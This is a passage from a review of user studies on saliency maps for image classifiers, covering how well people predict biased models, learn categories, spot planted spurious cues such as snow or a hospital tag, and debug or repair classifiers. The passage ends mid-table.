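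| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

With concepts and maps, people correctly predicted 94% of the biased classifier's answers, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM in the earlier study. With concepts alone, they predicted 85%, so the maps added nearly 10 points. On the leaves, the maps added less than 2 points, and the full method's score of 1.15 was barely above the 1.13 for SmoothGrad and the plain gradient.

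These comparisons are less reliable than those within Colin and colleagues' experiments. *CRAFT* reports the same baseline figures as theirs and lists no new group without maps. Its utility scores therefore compare people from two rounds of recruitment, which had somewhat different entry requirements. The new groups were also small, with 22 to 32 people each.

In the fox task, people who received concepts did worse than the original group without any explanation, and those with ACE's concepts averaged 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This counts against the idea that maps failed there only because they left out the "what", though perhaps the concepts were too coarse to capture the difference between two foxes. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers both lines of work, considers not only that the maps may lack information but also that the models may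 reason too differently from people. In that case, a better display would not be enough, and developers would have to train the model differently.

### Learning a category

Some researchers have used the same sequence of teaching and testing to train people to classify the pictures themselves. In these studies, the right answer is the picture's true category, and the map gives feedback on where to look. Müller found that this was the only kind of image-focused task in which maps consistently helped.

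In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught online workers to recognize five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina, or three handwritten Chinese characters. Each learner first classified 20 pictures. After each answer, some learners saw only the correct label. Others also saw a map for the correct class, which alternated with the picture every half second. The maps came from class activation mapping, a method closely related to Grad-CAM. All learners then classified 20 new pictures without feedback.

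When the teaching pictures were chosen at random, maps raised test accuracy from 51% to 63% on the retinal scans and from 47% to 59% on the characters, but only from 65% to 67% on the butterflies. Each group had about 40 learners.

The choice of teaching pictures could matter as much as the maps. Mac Aodha and colleagues also tried an algorithm called EXPLAIN, which selects typical pictures whose maps are compact and easy to read. It raised accuracy to 72% on the retinal scans, but accuracy on the characters was 46%, lower than when learners saw random pictures with labels alone. The fourth character in its sequence was unusually difficult, and most learners got it wrong, which may have misled them from then on. Accuracy rose to 65% after the team rated the clarity of the maps by hand and based the selection on people's judgements of which characters looked alike.

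Other experiments used maps that contrast two classes. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues looked for the region of a picture that would push the classifier towards another class if it were replaced with a region from a picture of that class. People learned to distinguish bird species better when they saw these regions along with the training examples.

*SCOUT* (2020) describes a stricter version of this experiment with the Kentucky warbler and another warbler, *Setophaga citrina*, which people can't tell apart by colour alone. Its maps highlight regions that are evidence for one species but not the other, and where the classifier is confident. Before the lesson, every learner answered "don't know" to all 20 test pictures. Learners taught with the maps then studied ten pairs of birds with everything outside the highlighted regions darkened, and afterwards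 classified 95% of the test pictures correctly. Learners who had seen the whole pictures scored 77%, and those who had seen only random regions scored 60%.

The 18-point lead over whole pictures is the gain from the maps. The low score with random regions is weaker evidence that a false map misleads people, because the darkening also hid parts of the birds they needed to see. Colin and colleagues' placebo groups could still study the whole picture, which may be why they lost so much less.

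Müller also cites a 2023 study by Wang and Vasconcelos in which maps given as feedback during training raised people's accuracy in a later test. She notes that these results match those for the leaf classifier. Recognizing leaves and predicting the classifier's answers are similar tasks when the classifier is usually right, because someone who learns to recognize the leaves will also predict most of its answers. The leaf experiment therefore can't fully separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of leaves.

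When a classifier is faulty, learning to predict its output is different from learning the true categories. A participant who predicted the husky classifier perfectly would have named the correct animal in only half of the pictures. If a teacher used the same maps to train people to recognize wolves, the pupils would learn to look for snow. Maps can teach a category only if the classifier relies on features that define it, and a teacher can check this beforehand by testing the pupils against the true labels. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it relies on the right features, and may be using the maps to find out.

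## Experiments in which people look for planted faults

Some researchers have planted faults in classifiers and asked participants whether the classifiers were fit for use. Colin and colleagues did not ask this of their participants, who learned the rule of a biased classifier.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

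The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no maps. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies and wolves apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

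| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without maps. Twelve students had found the pattern from the model's answers alone, helped by two mistakes that suggested the snow mattered, and some of the others might have found it on a second look. Being asked the same question again may also have led them to think their first answer was incomplete. A later, controlled experiment by Colin and colleagues makes it much more likely that maps help people find this kind of fault.

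Ribeiro and colleagues also tested highlighted words, using a text classifier with an accidental fault. It had learned to sort newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism partly by author names and header lines. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects. A second version, trained with many of these clues removed, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone who went by the score on held-out posts would have chosen the worse classifier. Online workers saw the most important words for both classifiers, at most six from each of six posts, and most of them chose the better one. Other workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and retraining without those words improved its accuracy on the websites. Neither test included people who worked without explanations. Highlighted words may also be easier to interpret than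 highlighted pixels, since a reader who sees an author's name highlighted knows at once what the classifier is using.

### Image or caption

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave people two possible answers about what a network relied on, the picture or the caption written into it. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. For one network the caption always named the object, and for the others a random word replaced it in some or all of the pictures. A network could therefore learn from the picture, the caption or both. The team then tested each network on pictures without captions, and if its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it had relied on the picture.

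Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk then judged either the network whose captions were always right or the one whose captions were always random. Each worker saw four pictures with their maps for each class and each of two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The worker rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales, and then rated their own confidence.

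Workers using the maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Workers who were wrong were "very confident" about as often as workers who were right. For cabs, the network with accurate captions had relied mainly on the picture, but workers rated the caption as more important. Whenever one of the two attribution methods led workers to the right answer, the other did not.

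The test on pictures without captions is an imperfect standard, because a network that is accurate without captions may still use them when they are present. This doubt applies to the network with accurate captions but hardly to the one with random captions, since random captions couldn't improve its accuracy. Workers who saw that network's cab maps couldn't tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more.

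Kim and colleagues proposed TCAV as an alternative to saliency maps. The user collects examples of a concept, such as pictures with captions, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these examples from other pictures. It then measures how much a step in that direction would raise the score for a class. This gives the user a number for each concept instead of highlighted pixels to interpret, but the user has to think of the concept first.

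### The black border

In another experiment with two possible answers, people did better than chance with some maps. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and said whether it had affected the classifier's answer. They knew which feature to check, but every picture had the border, so they could only have guessed without an explanation.

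The team's own method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), extends LRP. It draws a separate heatmap for each pattern the network has learned and adds example pictures in which that pattern mattered most. The experiment compared CRP with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and two other conventional methods.

| | Border mattered, people said yes | Border did not matter, people said no |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
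| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Grad-CAM was the best of the conventional methods, while people who saw Integrated Gradients performed at chance. Yet they reported the highest confidence, at about 77%. They and the LRP group also rated their maps the clearest, while CRP maps received the lowest clarity ratings.

A possible reason for the failure of Integrated Gradients lies in its formula. The value it gives to pixel $i$ is

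$$M_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the picture, $\bar{x}$ is the baseline and $f$ is the class score. With the common choice of an all-black baseline, $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero for every black pixel, and so is $M_i$. A map made this way can't highlight a black border, however much the classifier depends on it. If the team used another baseline, the fine-grained texture of these maps may still have made a broad border hard to see, as it apparently did with the snow in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

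With every method, people recognized the faulty classifier more often than the sound one. The Grad-CAM group said the border had affected the result in 47.4% of the cases where it had made no difference. If one in ten classifiers in use relied on such a border, and people made errors at the same rates as in the study, about 15% of the faults they reported with Grad-CAM would be real, compared with about 27% with CRP. Achtibat and colleagues caution that participants knew about the border beforehand, and that people exploring an unfamiliar model might do worse.

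### A quality check on dog classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and did not tell participants what to look for. Two were in the training data, which had spurious backgrounds or wrong labels. For the third, they reset some of the network's parameters to random values, as a programming error might. For the fourth, they gave a sound network pictures of a kind it had not been trained on.

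The team began by checking whether the maps contained signs of the faults. They pasted birds onto sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The team compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

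A second comparison gave scores from 0.78 to 0.98, but it is less informative. Its ideal map included each method's own map of the empty background, so a high score partly reflects similarity between two maps produced by the same method.

Wrong labels changed the maps much less. When the team flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, also produced nearly the same map after the upper layers of a network were reset to random values.

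For the experiment with people, the team used another classifier, which identified ten dog breeds. For the background fault, the team gave each breed its own scene, such as a canyon for beagles, a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. The label fault was more drastic than before, because the team randomized all the training labels.

The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Each saw dogs of four breeds at a time, with the classifier's predictions and maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether the classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

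Participants firmly rejected the classifiers with random labels or random parameters, and the one tested on breeds outside its training data. By far their most common reason was that the predicted labels were wrong. A classifier trained on random labels gives mostly wrong answers, and one trained on ten breeds can't correctly name an eleventh, so a tester who recognizes the breeds can spot these faults without a saliency map.

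The background fault was the real test of the maps, because the team showed dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, where the classifier could be expected to answer correctly. The average ratings were these:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Classifier with the background fault | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Opinions of the faulty classifier varied widely, and some participants recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from saliency maps and rely mainly on the models' predictions. The average ratings support this for Integrated Gradients, where participants rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the sound one. With the other two methods, they rated the faulty classifier 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than the sound one, which looks more like partial success.

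Every participant saw maps, so it is uncertain how much of that drop the maps caused. Dogs pasted into canyons might look suspicious even without a map. But the type of map probably mattered, because people were much more lenient towards the same fault when they saw Integrated Gradients, and the difference was statistically significant.

The rating scale may also miss cases in which participants noticed the fault. With every type of map, most participants reported that the faulty classifier's maps did not highlight what they had expected. But a person can notice that a classifier uses the canyon and still think it is good enough to sell if it names every dog correctly. The students in the husky experiment had to say how the classifier worked, which tests more directly whether they had found the fault. Adebayo and colleagues add that their participants may have relied on labels because dog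 breeds are familiar. A layperson couldn't check a classifier's answers on X-rays in this way.

### Faults that the user does not suspect

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) separated people who knew of a possible fault from people who didn't. It gives the example of an engineer who receives a classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that the classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-rays.

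They planted three signals in classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal went with a single class. To confirm that a classifier had learned the signal, they calculated a score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+s)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture without the signal, $x+s$ is that picture with the signal added, and $j$ is the class the signal appeared with in training. The score is the probability that adding the signal switches the classifier's prediction to $j$. The team called a classifier faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

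A map can be informative to someone who already suspects the tag. For hand X-rays that contained the tag, the faulty classifier's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blur, the similarity was 0.13 to 0.21, so even a user who suspected it would have learned little from the maps.

The engineer who suspects nothing may look only at X-rays without a tag, where the map has no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that faulty and normal classifiers produced for such X-rays and concluded that the maps would not alert her. For three of the four attribution methods, the two classifiers' maps of hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. But the engineer has only one classifier, so she wouldn't know that its maps were unusual without a normal one to compare.

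*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a classifier learned to recognize sheep by a red patch in the training pictures and then mistook another sheep for a cow. The paper concludes that a Grad-CAM map of the misclassified picture is not enough to find such a fault, and that one must examine the training data.

A saliency map can hint at a planted cue even in pictures that lack it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes a planted-fault test in which a white square always appeared in the same corner of car pictures. On pictures without the square, the peak of the faulty classifier's Grad-CAM map still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a gradient map. Someone who looked through many of these maps might wonder why they kept highlighting an empty corner. But no people took part in the test, and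 according to the textbook, such maps reveal a shortcut "only if you know to check".

The maps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged pictures to normal classifiers, which did not use the tag, the maps often marked it anyway. In the most striking case, the plain gradient maps for dogs, similarity (SSIM) to the ideal tag-only map was 0.76 for the normal classifier and 0.71 for the faulty one. A viewer therefore could not have told from a highlighted tag whether the classifier used it. SSIM is only a rough guide to what people see, but the high rate of false alarms in the border experiment supports the same conclusion. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes tests with watermarks, argues more generally that explanations respond to how prominent a feature is, not to how informative it is for the task.

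The team then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. A random half heard about possible spurious signals beforehand. Participants rated dog classifiers on the same scale as in 2020, with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, or no explanation. This time there was a proper baseline, since the last group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

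| | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasize that nobody without a warning clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and that among those with a warning, only the TCAV group did. But people shown SmoothGrad maps also gave the faulty classifier a lower median rating than people without explanations (3 against 4), and the difference was statistically significant among those who had not been warned. The maps seem to have made people hesitate, but not reject the classifier.

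The warning did not lower the SmoothGrad group's rating of the faulty classifier, so the experiment provides little evidence that maps work once people expect a fault. The main evidence for that is the comparisons of maps, in which the tag is visible to someone who chooses the right pictures. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. People who received a warning but no explanation rated the faulty classifier above the sound one, and there is no obvious reason why.

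### How much prior knowledge explains

Müller's review identifies fault detection as the best-supported use of saliency maps, while Adebayo and colleagues consider them of little help in finding faults. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A person who correctly names snow as the cue a classifier relies on has found the fault, and so has a person who sees that a dog classifier relies on the background but recommends it anyway. Only the first would count as a success if the measure were willingness to recommend the classifier.

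Prior knowledge also explains part of the difference in results, though not in a simple way. The students in the husky experiment were not warned about snow, yet 25 of 27 named it after seeing the maps. The workers in Kim and colleagues' experiment knew that the answer was either the picture or the caption, but they did no better than guessing. People can therefore sometimes find a fault without knowing in advance what it might be, and knowing the possibilities is not enough when the map is poor.

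The snow in the husky test was also easy to identify because it appeared in most of the wolf pictures, filled a large area, and was clearly not part of a wolf. The classifier's two mistakes provided further clues. A hospital tag is harder to find if it is absent from the pictures being inspected, and a blur has no outline to highlight. An engineer who suspects a tag can partly overcome these difficulties. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing pictures that contain the tag and requesting the map for its associated class, since the map for another class may not show the connection. An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose those pictures or that class.

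Experts can look for faults without being warned about a specific one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes work in which radiologists used saliency maps to judge whether a model of lung images relied on arrows, image borders or left and right markers, which they know have nothing to do with disease. The survey also describes a method that depends less on which pictures a person happens to inspect. Software groups similar heatmaps from a whole dataset, and a person inspects the groups. This helps because a cluster of maps that all highlight one corner is easier to notice than a single odd map.

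In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi divided this search into small questions for crowd workers. For each class, they selected the internal features that contributed most to a network's predictions. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the five pictures that activated a feature most strongly, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and judged whether the feature belonged to the main object or to something else, such as the background. Singla and Feizi then extended these judgements automatically to many more pictures.

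The workers only needed to know what the object looked like, not to suspect a particular fault. But Singla and Feizi planted no faults and had no comparison group without heatmaps, so their project does not measure how many faults workers miss or how much the heatmaps help. Asking workers whether a highlighted feature belongs to the object also does not catch spurious features that are part of it. In Selvaraju and colleagues' classifier of doctors and nurses, the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which a worker would have said belonged to the person.

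## Interviews and observed work with developers

In most experiments with planted faults, such as those of Adebayo and colleagues, the researchers chose which pictures and maps people saw. A developer who takes over a classifier has to decide which of thousands of pictures to examine, doesn't know whether there is a fault, and has to repair any she finds. Few studies have looked at such developers. AI experts took part in only 5.9% of the 68 studies that Müller reviewed, and the three studies she classes as work-related come from two papers. She searched the literature in February 2024, so her count leaves out newer studies.

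### When developers look at maps

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 people from 17 organizations with at least three years' experience as data scientists or engineers. They asked each person to imagine taking over a classifier that tells kitchens, bedrooms and other rooms apart for blind users, and to describe how they would decide whether it was ready for release.

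The participants mentioned almost no explanation method other than saliency maps, which they used for four purposes. One was to look for objects or textures that the classifier shouldn't be relying on. Experienced developers also judged the general shape of the maps, and one of them took very small highlighted areas as a sign that the network had been trained too long. Some looked through a random selection of maps as a last check before release. Most also used maps to explain a model to clients or colleagues, where a plausible map may work as well as a faithful one.

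Participants usually considered accuracy first. One said he stops looking at maps once a model reaches 99.9% accuracy. But developers who do this can skip models that badly need checking, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' high-scoring newsgroup classifier. Three quarters of the participants with moderate or long experience in computer vision discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewer prompted them.

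Only three of the 18 participants described testing their explanation of a fault before acting on it. One of them, suspecting that a classifier recognized kitchens by the colour white, would cover everything in the picture that wasn't white and see whether the probability of "kitchen" rose. The other 15 typically changed the data or the settings, retrained the network and checked whether it had improved. This takes longer. It is also a weaker test, because new training pictures can improve a classifier for reasons unrelated to the suspected fault.

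### A faulty bird classifier

People may not work the way they describe in an interview. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 people think aloud as each spent an hour debugging a working classifier. All had experience with machine learning. Six had built at most one computer vision model, five had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more.

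In the scenario, an intern had built a classifier for ten species of bird from pictures found on the web and then left the company. Participants had to decide whether the company could release it and, if not, what to improve. The researchers had planted several faults by choosing which pictures to train it on. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did, so the classifier failed on Gila woodpeckers pictured without a cactus. It had learned to recognize pine grosbeaks by the red of the males and often mistook the yellow females for American goldfinches. It recognized hooded mergansers by the water around them, which caused no errors in the test because the test pictures also showed water.

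Participants used a tool that the researchers had built for the study. One of its pages showed a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each species for each of the others. Clicking on a cell brought up pictures of the two species with their SmoothGrad maps, arranged in two columns of correct classifications and two of incorrect ones. The tool also listed features, such as "cactus", that crowd workers had named after looking at the maps. For each feature, it gave the share of pictures in which the map highlighted it and the share of those pictures that the classifier got right. Another page described how an expert would recognize each bird.

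Most participants started from a cell with many errors, formed a hypothesis from a few maps, and checked it against more maps or the word lists. Others started from the lists and then looked for the feature in individual maps. The maps and lists complemented each other. The lists showed that the classifier associated red with pine grosbeaks, but only the picture showed that lighting had given one American goldfinch a reddish tint, which explained why the classifier had mistaken it for a grosbeak.

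The researchers awarded one point for a fault with a suitable remedy and half a point for a well-described fault without one. Participants averaged 3.5 points, and the best reached 7. Five participants proposed adding classes as a remedy, for example by separating male and female grosbeaks.

These scores partly reflect help from the researchers, who let participants explore freely at first but later discussed four failures with them. Without prompting, participants generally didn't consider that a classifier might give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Those who found such a fault on their own often did so by accident, when they were investigating an error and noticed that the maps in the next column, of correct answers, highlighted something odd. Others spotted "water" or "branch" in the word lists.

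Experience with computer vision helped participants find faults, though not uniformly. Some participants with little experience found at most one because they didn't know where to begin, and hearing how others had used the tool was enough to get them started. Three of the most experienced participants also found at most one. They didn't want to search for faults by examining features, and the researchers left these three out of the plots of the results.

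The classifier had labelled a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both very experienced, proposed a plausible cause for the error. The others said they had no similar errors to compare it with.

Every participant had maps, so the study can't show how many faults they would have missed without them. People could guess the cause of some faults from the pictures and labels alone, for example when they saw a row of yellow grosbeaks labelled as goldfinches. Balayn and colleagues point out that most people in their preparatory interviews, who had fewer explanations or none, skipped checking their hypotheses. But those people were discussing an imagined model, while participants in the main study had a tool that could show them the next 20 maps with one click.

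### Misreadings

When forming hypotheses from maps, some participants mistakenly assumed that whatever a map highlighted in a correctly classified picture was a relevant feature, and that whatever it highlighted in a misclassified picture was irrelevant. In this classifier, the reverse could be true. For example, a map might highlight the cactus in a correctly labelled picture of a woodpecker and the bird's wings in a mislabelled one. A developer who made this assumption would approve of the cactus and try to stop the network from using the wings. Participants reconsidered when the researchers warned them about the assumption.

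The other mistake was generalizing from very few pictures. Some participants settled on a feature after a handful of maps, didn't check it further, and proposed fixes for a fault the classifier didn't have. They said afterwards that the word lists, which covered many pictures, could have prevented this. But the lists had a similar weakness, because some participants focused on striking features that appeared in hardly any pictures.

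Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, made such errors harder to correct. One participant concluded from a few pictures that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species. The participant then looked at other species, found colour highlighted there too, and stopped investigating without working out which colours and species were affected or looking for other faults. It was easy to stop because the conclusion was partly right. Balayn and colleagues describe only one person stopping early like this, but they also saw others misread maps after a brief look because the maps seemed to confirm a hypothesis.

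Only two of the 18 participants asked how the tool computed the maps, and none considered that some highlighted pixels might be noise. Four questioned the word lists, because a crowd worker who writes "wing" under a map doesn't know whether the network responded to the wing's shape, colour or texture.

### A few pictures or the whole dataset

In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) report the same problem from five developers who already used saliency maps at work. One said that judging a model by its maps often amounts to "cherry picking", because nobody can tell whether a few bad examples are a pattern or an accident. Another said they had no way to measure how much a fault found in some images affected the dataset as a whole.

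A small sample of maps can make a pattern look universal or miss it entirely. If the maps highlight a cactus in half of the pictures of a species, there is a one-in-eight chance that three randomly chosen maps will all show it, and a developer may conclude that the classifier always uses it. If a fault affects 2% of the pictures, a random selection of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing no example of it. Developers rarely choose at random. Looking at errors first makes some faults easier to find, but it also makes those faults look more common than they are and hides faults that produce right answers.

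Looking at more maps takes time. One of the five developers wanted to check the map of every picture, but writing the code to display them took so much effort that he usually inspected at most one category with many errors. Another had a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and examined only a few major ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues that the choice of pictures is crucial to whether debugging succeeds, and that evaluations had mostly ignored how quickly people find a fault.

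All five developers also said that once they had found a fault, it was hard or impossible to change the network's behaviour based on what they had learned. One recalled seeing maps that were plainly unreasonable, but his team had no idea what to do about them.

### Repairing a classifier through its maps

Sun and colleagues built a tool called DeepFuse to address these complaints. It runs an object detector over the highlighted part of every picture and lists the kinds of object it finds, most frequent first. The user marks which kinds are relevant to the task. DeepFuse then sorts the maps into reasonable and unreasonable ones, and the user corrects its mistakes. For each unreasonable map, it proposes an outline of the area the network should have used, which the user can accept or redraw. Finally, further training (fine-tuning) penalizes the network both for wrong answers and for maps that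 stray outside the outlines.

Twelve people tried the tool over two days, six from universities and six from industry. Eight had used maps to improve a model before. They were asked to repair a network that classified people in photographs as men or women. The researchers had added a green star to the corner of a third of the training pictures of men. In the pictures for diagnosis and for the final test, every woman had a star and no man did. The network correctly classified 74% of pictures without stars, but in the diagnosis set it misclassified 77.6% of the women as men.

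All 12 participants recognized the effect of the star, but this is weaker evidence for the maps than it sounds. Half of the pictures had a bright green star in the same corner, and no comparison group looked for the fault without maps. The researchers had also recruited people who understood that networks can rely on the wrong part of a picture, and had discussed this problem with them before they began.

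The repair had a partial comparison. Besides the 12 networks trained with participants' corrections, the researchers fine-tuned one in the ordinary way, without any outlines. The table gives the results on the test pictures, with averages for the 12 corrected networks:

| | Original network | Ordinary fine-tuning | With participants' corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.6% | 79.0% | 82.95% |
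| Overlap between map and person (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Maps that counted as reasonable | 51.8% | 79.4% | 89.55% |

Accuracy rose by 35 points, about 31 from ordinary fine-tuning and about 4 from the participants' work. All 12 corrected networks were more accurate than the ordinary one, but there was apparently only one ordinary network, so it is unknown how much its accuracy would have varied if retrained. The larger improvement in the maps is less surprising, because the training directly rewarded the network for keeping its maps on the person.

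The test pictures also can't fully distinguish a repaired network from one with the opposite fault. Every woman in them had a star and no man did, so a network that had learned "star means woman" would score perfectly. The better maps make this less likely for the corrected networks, but a test on pictures without stars, or with stars on both sexes, would have shown which they were.

The group of pictures with a reasonable map but a wrong answer hardly changed. An outline directs the network to a region of the picture, and in these pictures the network was already using that region. In the bird study, one experienced participant faced the same situation and used the expert's description of the species to work out which features the classifier had missed.

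DeepFuse reduced the labour. Participants averaged 25 minutes on the 500 diagnosis pictures, or about three seconds per picture, including redrawing outlines. At that pace, a million pictures would still take more than 800 hours, and five participants doubted that the method would work for large datasets. Six worried that people would disagree about where a network ought to look. The automatic sorting is also limited because the object detector detects only 80 everyday kinds of object. It can show that a map lies outside the person, but it cannot identify a green star or a hospital's tag on an X-ray, so someone still has to recognize what the highlighted patches have in common.

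Participants rated DeepFuse as easier than their usual way of finding weaknesses, with an average of 6 on a seven-point scale. They gave it an average of 5.5 for improving models more effectively than their usual methods, though two people preferred their own. Sun and colleagues chose not to run a controlled comparison, reasoning that the tool combined several new steps and had no clear equivalent. Participants were therefore comparing about an hour with a new tool to their memory of their own practice, and nobody measured how well they would have done with the pictures and error counts but without the maps.

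## Experiments in which people accept or reject the model's answer

Most people who use an image classifier have to decide whether to believe its answer, such as the name of a bird, but never debug the model. Researchers usually study this decision by showing people a picture with the model's label and asking whether the label is correct. Only some of the participants also see a saliency map.

### More agreement, fewer right decisions

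In a hypothetical experiment, a classifier labels 70% of images correctly. Showing people saliency maps raises their agreement with its correct labels from 85% to 90%, and with its wrong labels from 40% to 55%.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the label is right | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement when the label is wrong | 40% | 55% |
| Overall agreement | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy of people's decisions | 77.5% | 76.5% |

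Without maps, overall agreement is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 40 = 71.5%. Accuracy counts the correct labels that people accept and the wrong labels that they reject, so it is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 60 = 77.5%. A researcher who recorded only agreement would conclude that the maps increased people's trust in the classifier and miss that their decisions became slightly worse.

The change in accuracy follows a simple formula:

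$$\text{gain} = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of labels that are right, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the increases in agreement with right and wrong labels. In the example, the gain is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 15 = −1 point. As in the earlier bird example, the result depends on the mix of cases. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, the same change in behaviour would add three points. In both cases, however, people become worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. The gap between their rates of agreement with the two shrinks from 45 points to 35.

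The value of $p$ also depends on which cases reach people. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) includes a design in which software accepts the classifier's most confident answers and people judge only the rest. A larger share of these remaining labels is likely to be wrong, so a tendency to agree with the classifier lowers people's accuracy more.

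### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a classifier's labels. Of these people, 161 judged labels for ImageNet photographs, mostly of familiar things, and 159 judged labels for photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. ResNet-34 labelled both sets.

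Everyone saw the photograph and the classifier's predicted label and confidence score. Before each question, they read a short definition of the predicted class and looked at three training pictures that the classifier had confidently and correctly assigned to it. One group received nothing more. Two groups saw a map, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest class score. A fourth group saw placebo maps from software that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, the training pictures of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to the photograph's.

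Each group had between 30 and 35 people for each set of photographs. Participants answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 without. Thirty of the 40 counted toward the results, and the other ten had obvious answers. The team excluded anyone who missed one or more of those ten on ImageNet, or more than two on the dog photographs.

The classifier labeled a third of the test images correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. So someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

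| Average accuracy | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
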